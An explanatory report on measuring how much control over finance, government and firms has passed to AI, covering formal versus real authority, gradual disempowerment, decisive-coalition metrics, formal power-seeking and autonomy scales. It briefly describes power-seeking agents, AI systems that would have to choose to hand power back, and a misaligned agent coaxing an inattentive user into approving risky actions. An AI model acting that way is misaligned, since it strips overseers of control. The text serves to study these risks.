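# Measuring how much control over key societal functions has passed to AI

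## What it means for control to pass to AI

Companies, governments and individuals now let artificial intelligence (AI) systems make or carry out many decisions that a person would otherwise have made. This is delegation, and it is sanctioned when whoever holds the authority has permitted it. Most delegation is ordinary, such as a bank letting software block a suspicious payment or a shop letting software reorder stock. Researchers have begun to ask how far delegation has gone in key societal functions, the activities a whole society depends on, such as finance, public administration, defence and the running of large firms. They also ask whether people still control these functions, meaning that they can determine outcomes, including by changing or stopping what a delegate does. They worry about gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over society through many small handovers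 to AI rather than a single seizure of power.

A credit officer at a bank might receive loan applications in an order set by a system, each with a risk score, a summary of the applicant's finances and a recommendation already filled in. She reads each application, approves or declines it, and her name goes on the file. Tony Bader, a technology executive, uses a similar case in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) to argue that a signature shows who was accountable for a decision but not who shaped it. The case is an illustration, not evidence of how often banks work this way. It is useful because it separates four things that data on AI often combine.

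A bank uses AI as soon as software summarises a loan application. It delegates a decision when it lets the software decide something a loan officer would otherwise have decided, for example by declining every application below a certain score before she sees it. The officer loses real authority when the outcome follows the software's recommendation regardless of what she might have thought, even though she still has the right to decide. The bank can't take the decision back once it can no longer lend without the software, perhaps because it has dismissed the people who knew how to assess a borrower.

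None of these implies the next. A bank could delegate every small loan to AI but audit a sample each month, keep trained underwriters on staff, and switch the system off if the sample looked wrong. Another bank could require an officer to sign every loan, and so delegate nothing on paper, while its officers approve whatever the system ranks highest. If both banks were asked in a survey whether AI makes their lending decisions, the first would probably say yes and the second no, even though the first has kept more control.

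### Formal and real authority

Economists had words for the officer's position long before AI reached her desk. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model a superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects that look alike at the start. Each can spend effort to learn what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*. If she learns the payoffs, she picks her own favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only he learns them, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it, because a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. His favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α, a number between zero and one, measures how far his preferences serve hers. Her expected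 payoff is

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost to her of finding out. Real authority changes hands in the middle term. With probability (1 − *E*) × *e* the subordinate determines the outcome, although the superior could have overruled him at any moment. Approving without checking is the sensible thing for her to do in that position, which is worth remembering before anyone calls the credit officer lazy.

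*E* is small when a superior has many subordinates, and so less attention for each, or must decide quickly, and so investigates briefly or not at all. Both conditions apply to an officer with a long queue and customers who want an answer the same day. Aghion and Tirole also found that a superior may gain from being overloaded, because a subordinate who expects few interruptions works harder at finding good projects. That reason for leaving a delegate alone seems not to apply to software, because a scoring model does not work harder when it expects fewer interruptions.

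The model also explains why the override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that people reject or change, is hard to interpret. Suppose the software always returns a recommendation. A hurried officer properly examines 5% of her files and, when she and the software are both fully informed, would disagree with 10% of its recommendations, so she overrides 0.5% of them. A careful officer examines half of her files and would disagree with 1%, so she also overrides 0.5%. Yet the software holds real authority over 95% of the hurried officer's files and 50% of the careful officer's.

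Aghion and Tirole proposed measuring real authority by counting overrulings, using questionnaires, and examining whom decisions benefit. They warned that subordinates censor themselves, dropping projects they expect their superiors to reject. A lending model trained on loan officers' past approvals could similarly end up rarely recommending loans the officers dislike. The small number of overrulings would then reflect the officers' influence over the system rather than a lack of it.

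In their treatment of reversal, a principal can let an agent act without prior approval and keep the right to step in later at a cost. The principal will use that right only when the benefit of stepping in exceeds the cost. Suppose withdrawing a lending system costs a bank €2 million and would save it €1 million in an ordinary year and €5 million in a bad one. The bank will withdraw the system only in a bad year. If it then closes its underwriting department and the cost of withdrawal rises to €6 million, it won't withdraw the system even in a bad year, although its contracts and formal rights haven't changed.

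The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with the gap between the two kinds of authority in a lending case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness, had told a woman who was refused a loan that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. The CJEU reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the scoring company would not have to explain its method to applicants, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not have the information.

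The ruling suggests a practical test of how often the outcome follows the score, regardless of who signed. The test is imperfect because a bank might have refused most of the same people after a full review by hand. Close agreement between score and outcome would then show that the score predicts well, but would show little about its influence. Distinguishing prediction from influence requires some variation, such as cases in which the score was wrong and somebody could have noticed.

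If the officer has lost real authority, it also matters where it went. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to commercial language models. Park argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers still sign off on decisions. This is agenda control, the influence that comes from choosing which options decision-makers see. The vendor holds part of it, because the vendor's training limits which recommendations the model will give, and the client cannot undo that training by writing better instructions. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after such training and found the later version much less able to change its recommendation when the business context gave a legitimate reason to. So some of the control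 that appears to pass to AI passes from people at one company to people at another.

Control can also be lost at one level of an organization and kept at another. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that it is always relative to who holds it and at what level. The credit officer may have no control left over individual loans, while the bank's risk committee, which sets the cut-off score and reviews the losses, has at least as much as before. Measuring only the officer's control would show a loss that measuring only the committee's would miss.

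### Why it matters if no AI disobeys

The argument for measuring all this across a whole society comes chiefly from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that economies, states and cultures broadly serve people partly because people control them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy. People also have implicit influence because these systems have needed human labour and thought to function. For example, a government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, whatever its leaders feel about them.

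AI weakens the implicit part by offering a substitute for people. *Position*, the version of Kulveit and his co-authors' paper for the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, gives the example of a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits and so has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. Competition drives the process because managers and officials who keep humans in jobs that AI does better lose ground to those who don't. Each handover is therefore properly authorised and makes sense for the organisation making it. The changes also reinforce one another, since firms can use their growing economic power to shape policy and public opinion in favour of further replacement.

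In this account, people can lose control without any AI system breaking a rule. Every lending model could do exactly what its bank asked, and every bank could follow its usual incentives, while the system as a whole drifted away from what people want. A register of AI systems that lied, escaped or resisted shutdown could therefore stay empty throughout. Measuring the loss of control would require tracking human participation and influence directly, and starting early, because under this account the loss may become effectively irreversible.

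The argument is open to dispute. No modern economy has ever run without human labour, so nobody has seen what happens when the implicit part of human control is gone, and voting, law and habit might preserve more control than Kulveit and his colleagues expect. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including theirs, assume that technical progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. If anything, these objections strengthen the case for measurement. Whether those safeguards are holding is a factual question, and Kulveit and his colleagues themselves ask for metrics, such as the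 share of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

### Three families of indicator

The most obvious indicators measure the share of decisions that AI makes. These figures are directly relevant to delegation, and analysts can compare them across years and industries. But they omit what happens before a person approves a decision. A loan that a credit officer approves counts as a human decision, however little she had to do with it. The figures also don't show whether the bank could reverse its delegation to AI.

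Other indicators grade the systems themselves. An autonomy level describes how much a system does without a person's involvement. A tool that answers when asked ranks near the bottom of the scale, and an AI agent, a system that can take actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases, ranks near the top. The level doesn't measure what is at stake. A spam filter would rank high because it works with no human involvement, while a credit score that only advises would rank low even though it could determine nearly every refusal. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, cautions for this reason against equating delegated decision authority with autonomy. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) list autonomy as only one feature of a delegated task, alongside how critical the task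 is, whether anyone can undo its effects and how closely the delegator monitors it.

The remaining family measures whether people can audit a system, meaning find out what it did and why, and whether they can override it in time to matter. This comes closest to control as defined above, but its scope is limited. A bank might show that its officers catch faulty recommendations from one lending model and have five hundred other models that nobody has tested. People who can audit and override a system in a test also may not do so in their daily work, when the queue is long and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, has developed over months.

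Measures from a single family can therefore mislead in either direction. People can have firm control even when the AI share and autonomy level are both high, if overriding the AI is easy and they do it when they should. They can also have very little control when both measures are low, if the decisions left to them are formalities.

### What counts as a decision

Counting decisions is harder than it looks. Imagine a firm where, in one year, AI makes 1,000,000 fraud checks on payments and the directors make the only other decisions, voting on 100 matters at board level. By count, AI makes 1,000,000 of the firm's 1,000,100 decisions, or 99.99%.

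Decisions can also be weighted by the money at stake. If an average payment is worth €50, the checks together concern €50 million. If an average board decision concerns €500 million, the board's total is €50 billion, and AI's share falls to about 0.1%. The weighted and unweighted shares are both correct. The weighted share is closer to what people mean by control, but it depends on estimates. If the average payment were €5,000 instead, AI's share would be 9%. Money is also a poor measure of how much is at stake in a decision to close a hospital ward or select a military target.

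The unweighted share is also a poor measure of change over time. If the firm doubles its fraud checks and changes nothing else, AI's share rises by 0.005 percentage points. If the board instead hands ten of its hundred decisions to an AI system, which most shareholders would regard as a startling step, the share rises by only 0.001 points. An index built this way would mainly track the volume of small transactions.

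Aghion and Tirole's model gives a reason to expect real data to have this shape. In the model, a principal first delegates the decisions that matter relatively little to her. Early growth in AI's share of decisions should then come mostly from minor ones, and a steep curve would be weak evidence about the important ones.

Weighting has its own flaw, because it treats the million checks as separate events even though one model makes them all. If a faulty update causes the model to block every payment for a day, about 2,700 payments get stuck at once, which is far more harmful than 2,700 unrelated mistakes by clerks over a year. It is also unclear what counts as one decision. Someone at the firm chose the level of suspicion at which the software blocks a payment. An analyst could call that choice the decision and the million checks its execution, in which case people made 101 decisions that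 year and AI made none. Kulveit and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking about major corporate decisions, but someone must still judge which decisions are major, and whether a decision counts as AI's when AI drafted the options and directors chose among them.

Setting a baseline is also difficult because software was making decisions well before modern AI. Tomašev and colleagues mention early expert systems, which encoded specialists' knowledge so that organisations could delegate routine decisions to software. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people had already handed some choices to older algorithms. The complaint behind the CJEU ruling dates from 2018, and the score at issue came from mathematical and statistical procedures that assign a person to a group with similar characteristics.

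If the firm with the million fraud checks had previously run them on fixed rules, such as blocking any foreign payment above €1,000, replacing those rules with a learned model would raise AI's share of its decisions from zero to 99.99%. The human share would stay at 0.01%, so no decisions would have passed from people to AI. The switch could still reduce people's ability to audit and override decisions, because an employee could read the old rule, explain it to a customer and edit it in a minute, but might not be able to do any of that with the new model. An indicator of that ability would capture the change, while a count of decisions would misrepresent it. A sound comparison therefore needs to specify whether AI replaced a person, a rule or nothing at all, as when a firm starts checking payments that it used to let through unchecked.

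Even before AI, the people formally in charge of institutions never had complete control over them. Aghion and Tirole remark that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions, and that shareholders have limited control over their own boards. Comparing today's AI-assisted ministry with one in which the minister personally weighed every case would therefore greatly overstate the loss of human control, because no minister ever did that.

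### Adoption is not disempowerment

Most of the available numbers measure adoption. The World Economic Forum article cites OECD data showing that 8.7% of firms used AI in 2023 and 20.2% did in 2025. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to reading such figures as a loss of control because they do not separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone has AI write all their code, programmers may have lost something, or they may be getting far more done, which many people would welcome.

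The post mainly recommends supplementing adoption figures with other evidence, especially interviews and similar social research with people who use AI in a given job. Signs to look for include people reporting that they feel less in control, becoming less able to predict what a system will do, or rubber-stamping its output. For example, an artist who could once carry out a particular vision may now sift through whatever an image generator returns. Investigators can test for rubber-stamping by including cases that a reviewer ought to flag and checking whether she does. The post is more cautious about formal measures of power, which count the outcomes that someone could bring about, because a person holding a remote control for the universe with unlabelled buttons could in principle do anything but would not be much empowered.

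Some research has started to look for disempowerment in how people use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale analysis of real conversations with AI assistants, found, among other things, that some users appeared to follow AI-written scripts for personal decisions word for word. This is evidence about individuals managing their own affairs, and a different kind of study would be needed to learn whether the same happens in a ministry or a bank.

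At the bank, the planted-case test would be fairly easy to run. An auditor adds forty applications with a serious mistake in the recommendation to a month's queue and counts how many the credit officer catches. If she misses thirty-five, her approval is adding little, whatever the written procedure. A good result is harder to interpret. One commenter on the post points out that such tests focus on expected failures and overlook the institution's incentives. An organisation may avoid acting on a problem for fear of liability, or respond too slowly even when its staff have identified the problem correctly. The officer might spot all forty mistakes and still let most such mistakes through in an ordinary month, because she has to justify in writing every departure from the recommendation but doesn't have to justify an approval. The test would not detect this, but an interview might.

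## Formal models of who decides, and scales of autonomy

Boards, cabinets, courts and legislatures make many of a society's largest decisions. Whether people control what such a group decides depends on who its members are, how many of them must agree, and who chose the options they consider. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) turns these factors into quantities that an analyst could track over time. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups combine their members' preferences into one decision, and adds AI systems to the groups.

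### Counting coalitions

The model is based on decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to fix the outcome of a collective decision. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three or more members form a decisive coalition, which gives 16 in total. A minimal coalition is a decisive coalition that stops being decisive if any one member leaves. The committee has 10 of these, one for each way of choosing three members from five.

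Moon and Boudreaux propose to measure the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. The distribution shows how widely power is spread. If a five-member committee that decides by majority gives its chair a veto, the number of minimal coalitions falls from 10 to 6, each made up of the chair and two others. The chair still has one vote in five, but no coalition can win without her. Size is the number of members who must agree, which is three in this example. Composition is who those members are, which in this context mostly means how many are people and how many are AI systems.

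An analyst can work all this out from a list of members and a decision rule. The model's main attraction is that the same metrics could therefore describe a court, a corporate board or a central bank's rate-setting committee. The committees used as examples here do not come from RAND.

RAND's model has three pathways by which AI reduces human agency. In one of them, human disenfranchisement, fewer people hold decision-making roles. Suppose software takes over the work of two of the five committee members, and the city doesn't replace them when they retire. A majority now takes two members instead of three, and there are 3 minimal coalitions instead of 10, but every member is still human. If two more people retire and aren't replaced, one official decides everything, yet an analyst who tracked only composition would see no change because it is still 100% human.

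In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power, even without a legal vote, which changes the membership of the decisive groups. If a bank requires approval from its scoring model and either of two officers to issue a loan, the model belongs to both minimal coalitions, and the two officers together can't issue a loan without it.

If three people and two AI systems sit on the committee of five, 1 of the 10 minimal coalitions is all human, 6 have two people and one AI system, and 3 have one person and both AI systems. The three people can win on their own if they all agree, but the two AI systems can't. People fill 18 of the 30 places in these coalitions, or 60%, which is also their share of the seats. So with equal votes and a simple majority, the average composition of the coalitions gives no more information than counting the seats.

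If the two AI systems always vote alike, as they might if both ran on the same vendor's model, the 6 minimal coalitions that contain only one of them can no longer form, which leaves 4. The AI pair then needs one person's vote to win, while the three people can win without the pair only if they all vote together. If each person is equally likely to vote either way, the pair gets its way 87.5% of the time and each person 62.5%. If all five members voted independently, each would get its way about 69% of the time. Because the rules and seats have not changed, the drop from 10 minimal coalitions to 4 would be visible only in the voting record.

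Agreement between AI systems also matters across committees. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few models may in effect come to make decisions that millions of different people used to make. For example, 1,000 local planning boards might each have four people and one AI system, with every board using the same model. If the people voted as if by coin toss on one yes-or-no question, about 375 boards would split two against two, and the AI systems would settle all 375 in the same direction. An analyst looking at any one board would see an AI system with one vote in five and find no cause for alarm. Moon and Boudreaux's metrics would detect the pattern only if they covered the boards together.

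### Choosing what reaches the vote

Agenda control, the remaining pathway, does not require the AI system to have a vote. Suppose a five-person city committee can fund a clinic, a bridge or a school, and an AI system reviews the proposals and sends two of them to a vote. Two members rank the clinic first, then the bridge, then the school. Two others rank the bridge first, then the school, then the clinic. The fifth ranks the school first, then the clinic, then the bridge.

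If the AI system shortlists the clinic and the bridge, the clinic wins by three votes to two. If it shortlists the bridge and the school, the bridge wins by four to one. If it shortlists the school and the clinic, the school wins by three to two. The system's choice of pair therefore determines the winner, even though the people vote freely and sincerely.

The composition metric does not distinguish this committee from one that uses no AI, because each of its 10 minimal coalitions consists of three humans. To capture the AI system's influence, an analyst has to treat the shortlist as part of the decision. A project then wins only if the AI system lists it and three people vote for it, so each of the 10 minimal coalitions has four members, including the AI system. Changing only the description of the process therefore moves the AI system from none of the minimal coalitions to all of them,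 which makes the choice of where a decision begins at least as important as the mathematics that follows.

The city could restore all-human coalitions by letting any three members put an excluded project back on the ballot. That would work well with three projects that everyone knows about, but badly if the AI system had screened 400 proposals and nobody had read the 398 it rejected. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" because people don't know about the options that AI has removed. The city could have someone read a random sample of the rejected proposals, which would at least show whether the committee would have wanted any of those.

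Human advisers also choose which options a minister or committee sees, so a fair measure of AI's effect would compare its shortlist with the one staff would have drawn up.

### The end state

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state of this process, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The committee of five reaches this state if it keeps replacing people with AI systems that vote alike.

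| AI seats out of five | Minimal coalitions | Minimal coalitions without AI | People the AI systems need to win | People needed to win without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | not applicable | 3 of 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | impossible |

The human share of seats falls by 20 percentage points at each step. People can still win without AI after the first two steps, but not after the last, when they hold 40% of the seats and have no influence. Moon and Boudreaux intend their metrics partly for detecting such nonlinear changes, and this is where the metrics improve most clearly on counting seats.

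Stated this briefly, the end-state condition also fits a jury that must be unanimous, because its only minimal coalition is the whole jury. Few people would say that those jurors have lost control of their verdict. A single minimal coalition is worrying when it is small or includes no people, so the end-state condition makes sense only alongside the size and composition metrics.

A committee can also reach the end state in practice without reaching it under its formal rules. Suppose that, in the version with two AI seats, one of the three people always votes as the AI systems recommend, because she is busy or because they have usually been right. The AI systems can now count on three votes. In the formal analysis, every minimal coalition still includes a person, because the analysis treats her as someone who might vote differently. Real authority over the outcome has shifted even though formal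 authority has not, and the shift can't be detected from the committee's rules.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not be able to reverse the end state: the AI systems would have to decide to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from all the structures that had come to depend on it would be costly and complex. The first reason is a question about voting, and it has a parallel in work unrelated to AI. In *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, Gafni (2025) considers groups that use their voting rule to decide whether to replace that rule. He calls a rule self-maintaining if no other rule can replace it in this way. On the committee, a motion to abolish the AI seats needs three votes, so the people can pass it unanimously when there are two AI seats but need an AI system's vote when there are three.

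Real committees are less isolated than this. The city council could dissolve the committee, a court could annul its decision, and voters could replace the council. When one body reaches the end state, society loses control only if something similar has happened in the bodies above it. Coalition mathematics is also of little use for assessing lost skills or the difficulty of withdrawing the AI. Moon and Boudreaux address these separately, recommending that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making and that they keep the expertise they would need to do it.

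Counting an AI system as a non-human member also does not show whose wishes it carries out. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models deployed AI systems as social choice functions, rules that turn many people's preferences into one outcome, and argues that collective decisions arise at many points in their development. The composition metric would be the same whether residents had voted on how the committee's AI system should weigh cost against need or the vendor had decided privately, even though the system's vote would carry some of the residents' influence in the first case and the vendor's in the second.

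For high-stakes areas such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. The committee could require that any winning majority include at least two people, so two AI systems and one person would no longer be enough. The rule would be easy to write and check, but it wouldn't help against a shortlist or a member who always follows the recommendation.

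They also want researchers to develop evaluations of AI's effects on human decision-making, alongside existing tests of whether a new model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In June 2026 Boudreaux said he and his colleagues were developing such evaluations, which he called agency audits. Governments, companies and researchers could use them to assess each new model's possible effects. He suggested tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI system handles one task or many. He also suggested paying more attention to the trend than to any single figure.

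An audit of a model will probably capture only part of this. Auditors could test before release whether the model tends to narrow the options it presents or steer users towards the one it recommends. But the same model might draft memos in one ministry and approve benefit claims in another. Whether it belongs to a decisive coalition depends on how an organisation uses it, so auditors would have to study the organisation to find out.

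### Power as the ability to reach goals

The shortlist example shows that people can keep every vote while losing most of their choices. Some researchers therefore measure power by what a person could bring about, whatever the voting rules. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known formal version. They aimed to prove that, in many environments and for most goals, an ideally rational agent would keep its options open and gain power. The proof required a definition of power, which an analyst can also apply to people.

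They picture the world as a set of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another. A goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state according to how good it is. Power in a state is the agent's average success across many possible goals:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s* now, which the agent can no longer affect. *V*(*s*) is the total reward from *s* onwards if the agent always takes the best action for the given goal. Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ, a number between zero and one, so a higher γ means a more patient agent. The factor at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches one.

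Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With *k* such states to choose from, its power is *k*/(*k* + 1).

Turner and colleagues also prove that if an agent can move with certainty from one state to another and back, in one step each way, the two states differ in power by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A bank that could take its lending decisions back at once would therefore lose almost no power by delegating them. This bound would not apply if the bank had dismissed its underwriters and so could not take the decisions back at once.

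The measure depends heavily on which goals go into the average. Suppose an AI system cuts a manager's options from 1,000 to 10. If rewards are random, her power falls only from 0.999 to 0.909, because the best of ten options is usually nearly as good as the best of a thousand. If she wants only one particular option, the chance that it is among the ten is 1%, so her power falls from 1 to 0.01. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity, and note that goals which reward only a dead end give the dead end the highest power. For their theorem, it was enough to show that most sets of goals favour having more options, but anyone measuring the effect of a real shortlist would have to find out what the manager might actually want.

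A more basic objection is that *V*(*s*) assumes a person pursuing any goal always knows and takes the best possible action. Under the formula, the owner of the remote control with unlabelled buttons has enormous power, because an ideal player would press the right one. Turner and colleagues relax this assumption in an appendix but keep it in their main definition. The objection is serious for AI, because a government might have access to a model that could carry out almost any policy, but its officials might understand the model too poorly to tell what each instruction would do.

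Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take up this problem. They start with the probability *C* that a person will attain a given goal, discounted for delay. They calculate it from a model of how people behave, including their limited rationality and what they know about the AI system's actions. Individual power is then

*I* = log₂ of the sum of *C*² over all possible goals.

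The exponent makes reliable control count for more than luck. It could be any number above one, and Heitzig and Potham regard two as a natural choice. With an exponent of two, someone who can attain any of eight goals for certain has log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of power. Someone with a 50% chance at each has 1 bit, the same as someone who can attain either of two goals for certain.

A person whose remote control has 1,024 labelled buttons, each producing a different outcome, has about 10 bits of power. Without the labels, her chance of getting any particular outcome falls to 1 in 1,024, and her power falls close to zero. An older measure, called empowerment, would give 10 bits in both cases. It measures how much information a person's actions carry about the resulting state, which depends on the buttons having different effects but not on whether she knows what each one does.

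Under the same formula, an AI system can remove options and still increase someone's power. Suppose a recruiter with 1,000 applications might want any of ten kinds of candidate, and has a 50% chance of finding the right kind by hand. The squared probabilities sum to 2.5. An AI system then finds six of the kinds with 90% reliability and rejects all candidates of the other four kinds. The sum rises to about 4.9, so she has roughly twice as many goals effectively within reach. But she can no longer find the other four kinds, and whether the exchange is good depends on which four they are. A measure of empowerment is fairer to AI than a count of the options it removes, because it also includes the options the AI makes easier to reach.

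Heitzig and Potham combine individuals' power into a population aggregate that penalises inequality. In the simplest version of their formula, two people with 5 bits of power each have an aggregate of 4. If one has 9 bits and the other 1, their total is unchanged but the aggregate falls to about 1. Adding a person with unlimited power does not change the aggregate. So if AI made a few executives vastly more capable while most people lost a little influence, the aggregate would fall, whereas an average would rise and hide the kind of loss that the literature on gradual disempowerment describes.

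All this is still theoretical. Heitzig and Potham designed their measure as an objective for AI systems to pursue, and they leave estimation and testing to a companion paper. To calculate it for a ministry, an analyst would need a model of everything the ministry's officials might want, how they would try to get it, and what would happen. Such a model is conceivable for a simulated workplace but seems a long way off for a real ministry.

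### Scales of autonomy

Grading a system's autonomy is much easier than modelling the organisation around it, and engineers have done it for decades. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, set out a ten-level scale from which most later scales derive. In the version researchers usually cite, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives her a limited time to veto it. At level 7 it acts and then tells her, at level 8 it tells her only if she asks, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts and ignores her.

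The AI system that shortlisted the clinic and the bridge only narrowed the options, so it ranks low on the scale, at level 3 of 10. Yet it could determine which project the city built. The scale measures how independently a system acts, so it doesn't measure control over the agenda, which comes before any action.

Because a single number was too crude, Parasuraman and colleagues later extended the scale to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out (*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, 2026). A system might gather information with almost no human involvement and still need permission for every action. The car industry adopted levels of driving automation, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites as evidence that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry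 practice.

For AI agents, ARC adopts the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). They define autonomy as the extent to which developers designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name each level after the user's role at that level.

| Level | User's role | How the user takes part | Examples as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent when needed | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
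| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and can take over at any point | OpenAI Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and requests changes but can't take over directly | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or needs permission | Devin, Manus |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs and can switch the agent off | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

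Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They imagine an agent handling the same request, for research on generative AI's effect on the American economy, at different levels of autonomy but with the same model, tools and computer. At level 1, the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 3, the agent draws up a plan, asks the user what she would change and checks its sources with her. At level 4, it shows her the plan without asking for comments, and later interrupts her for a password or to confirm the format of the report. At level 5, she gets a finished report. Developers could build any of these versions from the same parts, so people don't have to give up control because a model is more capable.

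Level numbers from different scales are easy to confuse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out several scales, including an earlier one by Morris and colleagues that describes the AI's role, with level 2 as "AI as a consultant" and level 3 as "AI as a collaborator". Feng and colleagues' scale describes the user's role instead, so the user is the collaborator at level 2 and the consultant at level 3. Morris and colleagues also link higher autonomy to growing capability, a link that Feng and colleagues want to loosen. A report that firms are using "level 3 agents" is hard to interpret without knowing the scale.

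### One agent on two scales

Suppose a city's finance office has an agent that pays invoices, set up in an ordinary way. It checks each invoice against the order and pays anything up to €10,000 by itself, sending the finance clerk a list of these payments at the end of the day. Above €10,000, it prepares the payment and waits for the clerk's approval.

The agent is at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the clerk is an approver and the office has set the conditions under which the agent must ask. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, large payments are at level 5, because the agent acts if the clerk approves, and small ones are at level 7, because it acts and then informs her. The newer scale describes the working relationship as a whole. The older one is used for each type of decision separately, which makes it better for measuring delegation, although it takes more work to apply.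 *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel* likewise matches each of its five levels to an indicative range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

Neither classification shows how the office uses the agent. Suppose 200 invoices a day exceed the €10,000 limit, and the clerk spends most of her day reviewing them, at a little over two minutes each. If the office raises the limit to €100,000, she might review five a day. If it keeps the limit but gives her other duties, she might approve all 200 in ten minutes, at three seconds each. In all three cases, the agent is at level 4 in one classification and at levels 5 and 7 in the other. Usage logs, which record what people and agents do, could distinguish these cases.

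Feng and colleagues list meaningless approvals as an open question at level 4, and worry that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. They also observe that a level 4 agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as a level 5 agent that can earn money alone. Human-factors researchers had similar trouble with the older scales. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ frustratingly from what happens in real systems.

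Feng and colleagues propose checking an agent's level with an assisted evaluation. The evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If not, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until it does. The result depends on the success rate chosen. Suppose an agent completes 70% of tasks alone, 85% with approvals and 95% with consultation. It is at level 5 if the required rate is 70%, level 4 if it is 80% and level 3 if it is 90%. A better model would also raise the agent's level, even if the developers wanted the user to be just as involved as before. The test seems to measure how much help an agent needs, which is closer to capability than to the design decision in the definition.

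They also suggest that an outside body could issue autonomy certificates, each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. Changing any of these would require a new certificate. If such certificates became common, a public list of them would directly record how much delegation to each agent had been approved. It would not show how many offices ran an agent at its approved limit, or for what purpose.

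An autonomy level measures neither the stakes of an agent's decisions nor how widely the agent is used. It is the same whether one finance office uses the agent or ten thousand do. The average level across a country's agents would rise if offices switched to more autonomous software for ordering stationery, but would barely change if a defence ministry gave an agent authority over targeting.

Measuring human control is further complicated because Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. In a system of several agents, one agent often acts as the user of another. If the finance office assigned the approval of payments above €10,000 to a second AI agent, the first would still be at level 4, because it would still have an approver. To find out whether a person approves anything, an auditor would have to trace the chain of users until it reaches someone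 who can be held to account.

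## What surveys of firms show

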